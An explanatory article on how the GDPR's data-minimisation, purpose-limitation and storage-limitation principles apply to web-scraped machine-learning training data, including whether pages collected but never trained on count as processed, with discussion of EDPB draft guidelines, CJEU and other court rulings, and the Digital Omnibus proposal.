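# Data minimisation under the GDPR in machine-learning training, and the status of data collected but never used

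## How training data is collected and filtered, and the GDPR terms involved

Data minimisation is the principle, set out in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that an organisation may process only the personal data its purpose requires. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs how companies and most public bodies handle information about people. Developers of machine-learning models, which learn patterns from examples, usually collect far more examples than they train on and filter out the rest. Much of what they filter out is about identifiable people, so a developer can hold a lot of personal data that it never uses to train a model. This raises the questions of whether the developer needed to collect that data at all and what must happen to it afterwards.

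### From web page to training set

Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, get much of their data by scraping the public web. Scraping software automatically visits pages and copies what it finds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities and issues common guidance, divides scraping into four steps in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

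The developer first sets collection criteria, which determine which sources to scrape and which to leave out. Strict criteria lead to targeted scraping, for instance of only addresses ending in europa.eu or only pages in a given language. Untargeted scraping has few or no limits. A program called a crawler starts from a list of addresses, adds every link it finds and continues, so a short list can grow to cover a large part of the internet. The EDPB warns that a developer working this way may have limited knowledge of what personal data it is collecting. The criteria can also exclude sites whose owners object to scraping through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, or through a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors.

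In the next step, extraction, the crawler fetches the selected pages and transfers their data to storage. The developer then cleans the data by removing duplicates, stripping out leftover page code, putting dates and numbers into one format and deleting data it has no use for. In the last step, structuring and storing, the developer may apply further rules to exclude low-quality content, then arranges the rest in a format that training software can read.

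The developer stores the pages in the second step and starts cleaning them only in the third, so an unfiltered copy, the raw store, exists before anything has been removed. The fourth step produces another, smaller copy. Deleting a page from the smaller copy does not remove it from the raw store. Some filters can run before storage, however. The EDPB recommends that developers filter during collection for data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers. A developer can do this while a page is still in the computer's working memory, before writing anything to disk.

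Developers do not always train a model on all the data that remains after these steps. They select a training set from a candidate pool, which is everything they collected and can now choose from. Some of this selection overlaps with the quality rules in the EDPB's fourth step, and some depends on the model. For example, a developer building a legal assistant would keep different pages from the same pool than one building a children's tutor.

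Training comes last. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, treats it as one more transformation of the data, which produces the model's parameters, the numbers the model uses to compute its answers. In the survey's pipeline, the party that collects the data may keep a stored version of it in addition to what it sends on for training. The survey lists that store as a separate point of attack, open to anyone who gains access to it at any time, whether or not the model reveals any of the data.

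### Why developers collect more than they use

The most obvious reason to collect more data is the expectation that it makes a better model. Staab and colleagues call this conventional wisdom, but caution that unchecked collection can violate people's rights while bringing minimal benefit to the model. They note that careful minimisation can improve a model's performance and cut the cost of computing and storage. Developers already discard data for those reasons, separately from privacy.

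Developers also often cannot judge a page until they have it, because they can tell little from its address about whether the text is a duplicate, machine-generated filler or someone's medical history. The EDPB accepts a version of this point for sensitive material, since a scraper cannot always tell with reasonable certainty that a page contains such material until after scraping it. The argument has limits, because developers can rule out whole categories of site in advance, and fetching everything in order to inspect it is itself a choice of collection criteria.

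Staab and colleagues observe that stored data can also be reused to improve a model later or for a different machine-learning project. A page that fails the current filter may pass a later one. Websites also change often, which the EDPB gives as a reason scrapers need regular maintenance, so a developer that deletes its copy of a page may not find the same page again. These are sound engineering reasons for keeping a raw store, but whether they are also good legal reasons depends on how the GDPR defines its terms.

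### The terms of the GDPR

*Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 4 of the GDPR counts a person as identifiable if someone could single them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier or features of their physical, economic or social identity. Staab and colleagues give internet addresses, cookies and records of online behaviour as examples, and criticise privacy research that removes obvious identifiers but overlooks subtler or publicly available data. Published information still counts, so a public blog post about a named neighbour is personal data. If a dataset mixes personal and other data, the GDPR applies to the personal part.

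*Processing* is any operation on personal data, in a sense wide enough to include collecting, storing and erasing it.

The *controller* decides why and how personal data is processed, and is therefore responsible for it. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf. According to the EDPB, a developer that hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions on which sources and categories of data to collect will generally be the controller, and the firm may be its processor.

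The GDPR applies to controllers and processors with an establishment in the EU, wherever they process the data. It also applies to those outside the EU if their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

Article 5 of the GDPR then sets out the principles that all processing must respect. Three of them do most of the work on data that a developer collects and never uses:

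- *Purpose limitation* requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and bars it from reusing the data in incompatible ways. Ireland's national authority, in the Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, adds that the controller should determine those purposes at the time of collection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a bank that holds a client's data for an account and a loan. The bank may not share that data with insurance firms on the strength of the same contract, because the new purpose is incompatible with the old one, and it would need the client's explicit consent.
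- *Data minimisation* requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. The Commission puts the job of working out how much is needed on the controller.
- *Storage limitation* bars a controller from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose needs.

Purpose limitation and storage limitation both allow some leeway for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics, subject to safeguards. The remaining principles require lawful, fair and transparent processing, accuracy, and security. Article 5 also makes the controller responsible for complying with all the principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does, which the GDPR calls accountability. Demonstrating compliance is difficult with scraped data because, as the EDPB acknowledges, a developer may struggle to determine exactly what personal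 data the dataset contains, or about whom, but the duty still applies.

The legal commentary *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)* stresses that a controller must both satisfy the principles and have a *legal basis*, one of six grounds in Article 6 on which processing can be lawful. Consent is the best-known ground, but a scraper has no direct relationship with the people whose pages it copies and most probably could not ask them all. Private developers therefore often rely on *legitimate interest*. For this ground, the developer must pursue a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

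The GDPR gives stronger protection to *special category data*, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the data public. A controller relying on an exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Bank details and location records are not on this list, but the EDPB treats them as sensitive and gives them more weight when it balances interests.

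### Who interprets and enforces the rules

National supervisory authorities, such as the Irish Data Protection Commission, are mainly responsible for enforcing the GDPR. They are independent public bodies set up by the member states, and they receive complaints, investigate and impose fines. People can also take a controller to court directly. Breaches of the Article 5 principles fall in the highest tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of annual turnover. The authorities also publish their own guidance. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) noted that the Dutch authority published guidance on generative AI, and the French authority on AI agents, in the same month that the EDPB released its scraping guidelines.

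The EDPB's role is to keep these authorities consistent by giving opinions, settling disputes between them over particular cases and issuing guidelines. The guidelines interpret the GDPR but do not make law, so a court can read the GDPR differently. The EDPB describes its scraping guidelines as an attempt "to clarify the legal and technical implications of web scraping". A developer would still be unwise to ignore them, because the authorities that adopted them also investigate.

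The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the GDPR means, and answers questions that national courts refer to it. On special category data that scrapers collect by accident, the EDPB relies on the Court's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*, which concerned a search engine. The EDPB argues that the ruling can be relevant to scraping in similar circumstances, although the Court did not consider those facts, and it warns developers not to treat the ruling as a general exemption.

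Also, the scraping guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, and the consultation page for the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026* gave 30 October 2026 as the closing date. By mid-November the page still offered only version 1. The final text could take a while, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, took just over a year to go from draft to final version.

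The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. Member state governments rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text does include new safeguards that would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, as White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. At that point the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, and negotiations between the institutions could not start until it did. The definitions above remain the law until those negotiations conclude.

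### Four groups of pages

Suppose a developer established in the EU lists 1,000,000 web pages to scrape for training a text model. For simplicity, assume that every page contains information about an identifiable living person and that the developer does all the scraping itself, so it is the only controller.

The developer first excludes 200,000 pages by their addresses, perhaps because they belong to a social network used mainly by children, and never fetches them. It fetches the other 800,000. A filter drops 100,000 of these in memory, before they reach the disk. The other 700,000 go into the raw store and form the candidate pool. Later the developer filters out 550,000 of them as duplicates, poor text or material of no use to this model, and trains on the remaining 150,000.

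| Group | Pages | Where they leave the pipeline | What the developer held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetched | 200,000 | Setting collection criteria | Only the address |
| Dropped in memory | 100,000 | During extraction | The page, briefly, in working memory |
| Stored then discarded | 550,000 | Cleaning, structuring or selection | A copy on disk |
| Trained on | 150,000 | They reach the model | A copy on disk, and a model trained on it |

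These figures are made up and are not estimates for real pipelines. In this example, the developer stores almost five pages for every one it trains on, and most of the personal data it holds is not used in training. "Discarded" means only that the developer chose not to train on a page, so the 550,000 discarded pages stay in the raw store with the 150,000 it used unless the developer deletes them.

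## Does data that is collected and never used count as processed?

Personal data that is collected and never used still counts as processed, because the definition of processing in Article 4(2) of the GDPR includes collection, storage and erasure as well as use. A developer that scrapes a page about someone processes that person's data when it collects, keeps and deletes the page, even if it never uses the page to train a model. This is arguable only in marginal cases, mainly those involving pages that a filter drops within a fraction of a second and information that the developer cannot connect to anyone.

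### What the definition covers

Article 4(2) lists operations that count as processing, starting with collection, recording, organisation, structuring and storage, continuing through retrieval, consultation and use, and ending with restriction, erasure and destruction. The words "such as" introduce the list, so use is one example among others with no special status, and an operation missing from the list can still count.

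The GDPR lists restriction as a form of processing, and Article 4(3) defines it as marking stored data in order to limit its processing in future. A company that freezes records so that nobody can work with them is therefore still processing them. The definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12) also covers data that a controller merely stores. If an intruder copies a raw store of pages that the developer never trained on, the developer has had a personal data breach.

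The GDPR applies to personal data that a developer scrapes, even if the files are stored unsorted. Under Article 2(1), it covers manual processing only if the data belongs in a filing system, meaning a structured set searchable by specific criteria. Automated processing has no such condition, and scraping is fully automated.

The EDPB applies the GDPR's definition of processing to each stage of the pipeline. Its scraping guidelines name extraction, cleaning, structuring and storing as processing operations. Cleaning includes deletion, so discarding data also falls under the GDPR. The EDPB also describes controllers as processing sensitive data they never meant to collect. If a controller can tell what a page contains only after scraping it, the EDPB considers that the processing has already happened by then. The guidelines add little here to the wording of the GDPR.

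"Never used" is also an imprecise description of discarded data. A filter has to read a page to reject it, a deduplication program compares the page with others, and a quality classifier computes a score from its text. Article 4(2) doesn't limit "use" to training, though developers call such pages unused because no model trained on them.

### Collection and storage in the courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted this definition, or almost identical wording, several times. The case closest to web scraping is *Google Spain and Google* (2014), decided under Directive 95/46, which the GDPR replaced. Mario Costeja González wanted old newspaper notices about his debts removed from Google's results for his name. Google argued that a search engine does not process the personal data on other people's pages, because it handles everything it finds without separating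 personal data from the rest.

A developer that scrapes without targets could argue that it does not distinguish personal data from other information, but the CJEU rejected that argument from Google. An operator that automatically and systematically explores the internet collects personal data, then retrieves, records, organises and stores it. The definition of processing lists those operations "expressly and unconditionally", so they are processing whether or not the operator makes that distinction. It also did not matter that the data was already public or that Google left it unaltered.

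Unlike a company that only stores raw data, Google showed the data to anyone who searched for a name. The CJEU relied on this when it explained why search engines can affect people's privacy so much. But the court did not need this fact to classify collection and storage as processing, because it listed them separately and mentioned disclosure only "as the case may be".

The CJEU considered stored but unused data in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, a 2020 judgment on French and Belgian surveillance law. The laws required telecoms and internet companies to retain traffic and location data, which records who contacted whom, when and from where. The CJEU held that retention itself interferes with the rights to private life and data protection, even if the information isn't sensitive and nobody suffers any inconvenience. It called later use "irrelevant", since access to the data would be a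 separate interference. It also reasoned that merely holding so much data creates a risk of abuse and unlawful access.

Interference with a fundamental right is a different concept from processing, so that passage supports the answer only indirectly. Another part of the judgment concerns Article 4(2) itself. French law also required the companies to analyse all their users' data automatically, checking it against parameters set by the authorities to detect terrorist threats. The CJEU classified this screening as general and indiscriminate processing of every user's data, in the form of use. It treated any later collection of data about people whose records matched as a separate matter. The companies had therefore used even the records that did not match.

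A training-data filter similarly tests every page against set criteria and lets some through. By the CJEU's reasoning, a developer uses even the pages it rejects, although for a different purpose and with far less effect on the people concerned.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court, had already ruled on storage in 2008 in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. Police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had no conviction. The court held that "mere storing" of data about someone's private life is an interference and that later use "has no bearing on that finding", in a passage that English judges quoted in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*. The European Court of Human Rights added that whether information touches on private life at all depends on the context in which the authorities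 recorded it, the nature of the records, how they use them and what the results may be. A court could therefore treat a DNA sample and a scraped forum post differently.

The CJEU cited other rulings of the Strasbourg court by analogy when it called later use irrelevant, and it treats the Convention as a minimum standard. Its agreement with the Strasbourg court is therefore not independent confirmation.

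The CJEU's *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024) went further than any of these cases. Austrian police investigating drug trafficking seized a man's phone and twice tried to access its contents without authorisation from a prosecutor or a court, failing both times. The CJEU held that police who seize a phone and handle it with a view to extracting and consulting its data have begun processing, even if they never gain access. It rejected the argument of Ireland, France and Norway that the law covers only processing that someone has actually carried out.

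One of the CJEU's reasons for treating an attempt to access phone data as processing was purpose limitation. A successful attempt would let the police collect the data immediately, so they must settle their purpose before trying. Another reason was legal certainty, because neither the police nor the phone's owner could know in advance whether the law applied if that depended on the attempt succeeding. The CJEU was interpreting Directive 2016/680, which governs data protection in policing, but the directive defines processing in the same words as the GDPR.

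The point about legal certainty applies well to scraping. When a developer fetches a page, it does not yet know whether it will train on that page. If processing began only with training, the developer would have no rule to follow when collecting the page. The legal status of everything in the raw store would also be uncertain until the developer trained on it or deleted it.

### Processing, lawfulness and seriousness

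Classifying an operation as processing means only that the GDPR applies to it. Whether the processing is lawful depends on its legal basis, on principles such as data minimisation, and partly on how seriously it affects people.

In the phone case, the police's failed attempts were processing, but that did not make them unlawful. According to the CJEU's press release, *Access by the police to data contained in a mobile telephone* (2024), such access may be a serious or even particularly serious interference, but police may still seek it for offences that are not serious crimes. They need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority, and the access must be proportionate. In the judgment, the CJEU judged the seriousness of the interference partly by the nature and sensitivity of the data that the police could reach.

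The CJEU found that the French screening programme was processing and that the interference was particularly serious, because it covered people with no link to terrorism. It could still be lawful for a strictly limited period, subject to independent review, if the state faced a genuine and serious threat to national security. The authorities had to publish general information about the screening, but they had to notify a person individually only if that person's data matched and they went on to identify and investigate them. People whose data matched nothing were therefore entitled to less information, but the law still covered them.

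Private developers do not need a national security threat to justify scraping. If they rely on legitimate interest, they must weigh that interest against how seriously the scraping interferes with people's rights. The EDPB considers that the interference increases as a controller scrapes more websites. By that measure, the developer in the earlier example has to account for all 800,000 pages it fetched, not only the 150,000 it trained on.

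Many arguments that unused data should not count as processed are arguments that the processing did little harm. They are often good arguments, but they bear on how competing interests should be weighed rather than on whether processing took place.

### Data captured for an instant

If a filter deletes a page from working memory a few milliseconds after it arrives, and no human ever sees it, it is hard to say how this has affected anyone.

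Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in 2008, in a case about police cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and compared them with lists of wanted vehicles. The court held that a scan did not interfere with a driver's right to informational self-determination, the German constitutional right to control one's own data, if the system compared the plate at once, found no match and deleted it immediately without trace. Both the law and the technology had to guarantee this.

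The court reversed that position in December 2018, in a case about number-plate checks in Bavaria. It held that the checks interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate the cameras read, including those whose plates produce no match. The police can find the wanted cars only by checking all the others, so they have an interest in each plate until they have checked it.

In the 2018 decision, however, the court still saw no interference where a system picks up data unintentionally, purely for technical reasons, and deletes it immediately, anonymously and without trace, while the authority has no interest in it. This exception is the part of the decision most useful to a developer. A developer could argue that it describes a filter that removes telephone numbers from pages in memory, because the developer never wanted the numbers and uses the filter only to get rid of them.

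The German court's reasoning is persuasive on how serious the interference was, but much less so on whether there was any processing. The court was applying a national constitutional right against the state and asking whether there was an interference. Article 4(2) of the GDPR sets no minimum duration for processing, does not require anyone to look at the data, and lists erasure as a form of processing. The CJEU treated the screening of records that matched nothing as processing, and in the phone case it found processing even though the police saw no data.

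The exception also fits a filter that removes telephone numbers from pages the developer keeps better than it fits a quality filter that rejects whole pages. A developer that fetches a page to judge whether it is good enough for training is interested in that page until it has judged it, much as the police are interested in each number plate.

In *Bridges*, English courts considered momentary capture by facial recognition cameras that police used in South Wales. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and discarded the data almost at once if there was no match. In 2019 the High Court held that this still interfered with the right to private life, relying on the storage passage from *Marper*, but found the interference justified. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful, partly because the legal framework left too much to the discretion of individual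 officers. The question of justification arose in both courts only because the capture itself counted as an interference.

Developers have legal reasons to filter early even if deletion within milliseconds is processing, which would put them under the same law as a developer that keeps everything. Filtering during collection helps them comply with data minimisation, and the EDPB lists prompt deletion of unnecessary data among the measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test for legitimate interests when it would otherwise fail. If early deletion took the data outside the GDPR, developers would have no legal duty over what the filter reads or whether it works.

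No CJEU judgment deals with a scraper that filters pages in working memory, so the point could still be disputed. But a developer would need to persuade the court to read a threshold into the definition of processing, which it has so far declined to do.

### Data that the holder cannot link to anyone

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a developer could admit that it collects and stores pages but deny that they are about anyone it can identify. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if the controller or another person could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends on cost, time, the technology available and technological developments.

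Lawyers have long disagreed about that reference to another person. On an absolute reading, data is personal for every holder if anyone could identify the individual. On a relative reading, the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The CJEU has moved towards the relative reading. In *Breyer* (2016) it held that a website visitor's dynamic IP address was personal data for the site's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying the visitor using information held by the visitor's internet provider.

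The CJEU developed this further in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

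The CJEU held that pseudonymised data, which can be attributed to a person only with additional information kept elsewhere, is not necessarily personal data for every holder. If Deloitte really had no reasonable way to identify who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data in its hands. The Board's duty to inform people, however, arose when it collected the comments and depended on whether the Board itself could identify the writers at that point, which it could.

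This helps scrapers less than it might seem. A raw web page often carries names, and the developer usually knows the page's address, so it can look the person up without a key held by someone else. In one example in the EDPB's guidelines, a developer collects social media and forum posts going back twenty years, with no direct identifiers in the data. The EDPB still says the developer must inform the people who wrote the posts, although a public notice is enough because contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort.

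Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to identify people does not have to gather extra data merely to comply, and some individual rights do not apply unless the person supplies information that identifies them. Difficulty in identifying people therefore reduces a controller's duties, but the GDPR still applies to the data.

Whether people can be identified from data can also change while the data is in storage, since recital 26 takes account of technological developments. The EDPB warns that someone could use an AI model to identify people who meant to write anonymously, especially if the model has access to web search. A developer that once had good reason to regard a collection of forum posts as anonymous would need to check again before relying on that conclusion years later.

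*EDPS v SRB* is more likely to matter later in the pipeline. Suppose a developer replaces the names in its candidate pool with codes, keeps the key and sends the text to another company for that company's own research. The recipient might hold no personal data if the text itself doesn't identify anyone, but the developer would still hold the personal data it had collected.

### The redefinition that member states dropped

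The European Commission's amendment to the definition of personal data, part of the Digital Omnibus, would have written the relative reading into Article 4. Under the amendment, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a possible later recipient could.

The campaign network EDRi argued in its *Assessment of the first draft*, an analysis of an early compromise text among member states, that this definition is more than a technical detail because it decides when a fundamental right applies. Data often passes through several companies. Under the proposal, one company could apply the GDPR to a dataset while the next concluded that the GDPR did not cover it, and each would have to reassess the data whenever it combined or transferred it. EDRi expected large companies to gain most from the resulting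 disputes because they have more lawyers and engineers.

EDRi also objected that the Commission had turned *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling on very specific facts, into a general rule. The objection is only partly convincing. The facts were unusual, but the CJEU's statement that pseudonymised data need not be personal for every holder was not limited to them. The relative reading therefore remains part of the case law without the amendment. The amendment would have added a fixed rule to the GDPR under which only the holder's own means of identifying people counted.

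The compromise text that EDRi analysed deleted the redefinition, and the Council of the EU kept that deletion in its negotiating position. The dispute may now move to guidance, because the draft gave the EDPB the new task of advising on pseudonymisation, including criteria for when pseudonymised data may stop being personal for certain organisations. EDRi also worried that a new recital could encourage too broad a reading of the relative approach.

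In an October 2026 essay, Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomed the withdrawal of the redefinition but warned that attempts to revive it continue. *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), the Swedish law firm Lawgent's summary of the essay, adds that Korff thinks adopting the redefinition would fundamentally undermine data protection, in breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

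The outcome makes little difference for most scraped pages. A page that names someone would still have been personal data under the Commission's wording, because any developer can find out online who that person is. The change would have mattered more for text without names and for companies that receive pseudonymised data from others.

### The four groups in the example

Every page in the earlier example is about an identifiable living person, so the only remaining question is what the developer did with each page.

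| Group | Pages | Does the developer process personal data? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fetched | 200,000 | Not the contents of the pages, but possibly their addresses | Clear for the contents, arguable for the addresses |
| Dropped in memory | 100,000 | Yes, by collecting, filtering and erasing | Very likely, but no CJEU ruling on these facts |
| Stored then discarded | 550,000 | Yes, by collecting, storing and filtering, and by erasing if it deletes them | Clear |
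| Trained on | 150,000 | Yes, by all of these operations except erasure, and by training | Clear |

The developer processed the contents of every page except those it never fetched. *Landeck* doesn't change this, because the developer decided not to try fetching those pages. However, its list of their addresses may contain personal data. A social network often puts a username in the address of a profile page, and a username is an online identifier, which Article 4(1) mentions. A developer that stores 200,000 such addresses in order to avoid them could be processing personal data about 200,000 people, and if the network is mainly for children, the list also suggests that they are children. A developer that blocks the network's whole domain doesn't need such a list.

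*Landeck* might matter when a developer tries to fetch a page and cannot, for instance because the site responds with a CAPTCHA. The crawler requested the page to extract its text, and would have collected it at once had the request succeeded, as with the phone. But the police had the phone and knew whose it was, while the developer may know nothing about the page except its address. Whether a failed request counts as processing is therefore arguable, though the answer matters little if the developer obtains nothing and moves on.

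The developer's best argument for the 100,000 pages dropped in memory is the German exception for data that a system picks up by accident. That exception fits poorly because the developer fetched these pages deliberately and wanted to assess their quality. The developer also needs to check that the pages are gone. A log that records each rejected address with the reason for rejection, such as "medical content", would be stored information about the people on those pages.

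The developer is clearly processing the data on the 550,000 rejected pages for as long as it stores them, and it needs a justification for that whole period. The same is true of its copies of the 150,000 pages it trained on.

The groups differ much more in seriousness. An intruder could steal a page in the raw store, or a colleague could reuse it, whereas a page that spent a few milliseconds in memory leaves no copy. Content matters too, so one stored page about a stranger's illness may be more serious than thousands listing the opening hours of named shopkeepers.

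Legally, the developer processed the personal data on all 800,000 pages it fetched. It must be able to justify collecting the 650,000 it did not train on, and its decision to discard them could suggest that it never needed them.

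## What data minimisation requires when data is collected

Whether a developer can justify fetching pages that it never trains on depends mainly on data minimisation. Most disputes about training data depend on the last requirement in Article 5(1)(c), that personal data be limited to what is necessary.

### Adequate, relevant and necessary

The requirement that data be *adequate* sets a lower limit, because a controller with insufficient data for its purpose may treat people badly. Developers rely on this when they argue for collecting more. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310269*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that "necessary" data should include the large volumes needed for robust training, good outputs and the reduction of bias. The point about bias has some merit, since a model trained on the writing of one social group may work poorly for others, but it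 supports collecting the missing kinds of text rather than more of everything.

To be *relevant*, data must have a connection to the purpose. A forum thread about a neighbour's divorce has no obvious connection to a tool that drafts contracts, but a developer building a conversational model could argue that it needs ordinary people's chat.

The GDPR requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary", which is stricter than the 1995 directive's requirement that data not be excessive. Under Recital 39, controllers should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve their purpose by other means. Article 25(2) applies the necessity requirement to how much data a controller collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores them and who can access them. A developer therefore cannot meet the principle just by training on a small share of the data it collected.

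The developer must also need the personal data itself, not just the text that contains it. For example, a developer may need to train a model on how people write about illness without needing the fact that a particular woman in Graz is ill. If a page is useful for training but the name on it adds nothing, the page passes the test but the name does not.

### Necessary for which purpose

Whether data is necessary depends on the purpose, which the developer chooses. Most of the web is irrelevant to training a German-language legal assistant. For a general-purpose model that answers questions on any subject, almost any text is relevant and more of it usually helps, so the necessity test excludes very little. The lobby submission lists the GDPR's requirement of a specified purpose as a problem for general-purpose AI. That describes the conflict fairly, but a developer could also read the requirement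 as a reason to specify a narrower purpose.

The EDPB distinguishes the purpose of processing from the interest behind it, which is the broader benefit a controller hopes to gain. Where a developer has not yet decided how people will use a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends describing the objective of the development, for instance whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external to the organisation. This description helps an authority judge whether the interest is legitimate, but it does little to narrow the data, because knowing that a model is commercial does not help anyone decide which pages are needed to train it.

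For general-purpose models, then, minimisation can rule out kinds of data that no language model needs, such as telephone numbers and bank transactions, and it can require a developer to explain the overall scale of its scraping. It is much less useful for deciding which individual blogs to include.

### Deciding before the pages arrive

Developers often cannot judge a page before fetching it, so testing each page in hindsight would make every discarded page a breach, and no scraper could comply. But if developers only had to believe the data might be useful, almost any scrape would pass.

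In its draft guidelines, the EDPB takes a position between these. It says the controller must collect only necessary personal data, but it acknowledges that this is a "major challenge" for large-scale scraping and accepts that data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data. It asks the controller to carry out an assessment before scraping. In practice, the developer has to assess categories of data and sources, because it has not yet seen any pages.

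The EDPB then sorts the measures by time. Before collection, the controller should:

- consider synthetic data, meaning artificially generated records, in place of personal data;
- define precise collection criteria and make an inventory of the data;
- filter out categories it does not need, if it can separate them from the rest;
- exclude sites that by their structure contain such data, and sites that clearly oppose scraping.

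During and after collection, a developer should remove data with a recognisable format and, where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data or strip out or mask people's identities. The EDPB uses "must" for the minimisation principle and "should" for these measures. A developer could probably omit one for a good reason, but under the accountability principle it would have to be able to show that reason.

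One item on the list, excluding sites that block crawlers, has little to do with whether the developer needs the data, since the text on those sites may be just as necessary as text from any other site. The exclusion makes more sense as respect for what the site's owner and users expect. By placing it under minimisation, the EDPB gives developers a clear instruction, but the wording of Article 5(1)(c) supports it only loosely.

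In the guidelines, the EDPB also wants developers to avoid personal data that is not necessary "for the development of the model". This wording helps developers because development includes more than training. A developer that fetches a page, judges it and rejects it has arguably used that page to develop the model, just as an employer filling a job needs to read applications from people it does not hire. The comparison is imperfect because applicants send in their own applications and have some idea who will read them.

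France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took a similar position in its 2025 recommendations on scraping. Developers should set precise criteria in advance and delete any irrelevant data they still collect as soon as they identify it. By including a duty to delete, the CNIL acknowledges that some unnecessary collection is unavoidable, and compliance then depends partly on how quickly the developer acts. The CNIL has also accepted that large training sets do not necessarily breach minimisation, as the lobby submission points out.

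Because data minimisation is assessed before collection, a developer is judged partly on what it learned from earlier scrapes. On its first scrape, it may not know that a group of sites consists mostly of machine-generated filler. By the third, it will know this from its own filtering records, and fetching those sites again becomes hard to defend. The test therefore gets stricter for a developer that scrapes repeatedly, even though the law's wording stays the same.

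### How the Court of Justice treats open-ended collection

The Court of Justice has not ruled on minimisation in AI training, but it has decided two cases in which a controller wanted data without a clear end point.

In *SS SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (C-175/20, 2022), the Latvian tax authority asked a company that ran an online advertising site for monthly data on the vehicles offered there, including sellers' telephone numbers, with no end date. The Court of Justice held that minimisation applied to the authority, because even a public body acting in the general interest may not collect personal data in a generalised and undifferentiated way. The authority had to show that it had tried to keep the amount of data as small as possible. It could still obtain the data if it needed them for its specific purposes and if the period they covered was no longer than strictly necessary, which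 the Latvian court had to check.

The tax authority's request resembles the filtering of a candidate pool, because the authority wanted many advertisements in order to find the few that mattered, and most sellers had presumably done nothing wrong. The Court looked at the limits on the request and did not require the authority to prove that each seller was a likely tax evader. This suggests that a developer may also gather more than it ends up using, provided that it sets real limits. But the tax authority, unlike a private developer, had a legal task and a reason to look at every car on the site.

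*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024) is less favourable to developers. Meta, which owns Facebook, collected data about its users' activity on its platform and on other websites, and used the data to target advertising. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued, and Austria's Supreme Court asked whether minimisation allowed a platform to use all the personal data it held for advertising, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. The Court ruled that it did not. It repeated the rule from the Latvian case against generalised and indiscriminate collection, and left the national court to decide which data were necessary.

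An untargeted crawler can collect data in a very similar way, taking whatever it finds, from any year and of any type. Scraping is less intrusive for each person, because Meta combined its data into profiles of individual users to show them particular advertisements, whereas a developer training a text model usually has no interest in any one person. But the Court based its rule on the minimisation principle and stated it for controllers in general, so a court would probably apply it to scrapers as well.

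The ruling does not settle how much restriction is enough, because it concerns a company that set no limits on time or type of data. A developer that excludes sensitive sites, sets a cut-off date and restricts the languages it collects falls outside those facts. A developer that excludes a handful of sites and fetches the rest of the web technically has collection criteria too, but it would be in a much weaker position.

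### Necessity as part of legitimate interest

Developers that rely on legitimate interest must also meet the necessity test in Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued at the Irish authority's request, splits this test into two parts. The processing must actually allow the developer to pursue its interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of pursuing it. The EDPB tells authorities to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data and whether it is proportionate, also in light of minimisation.

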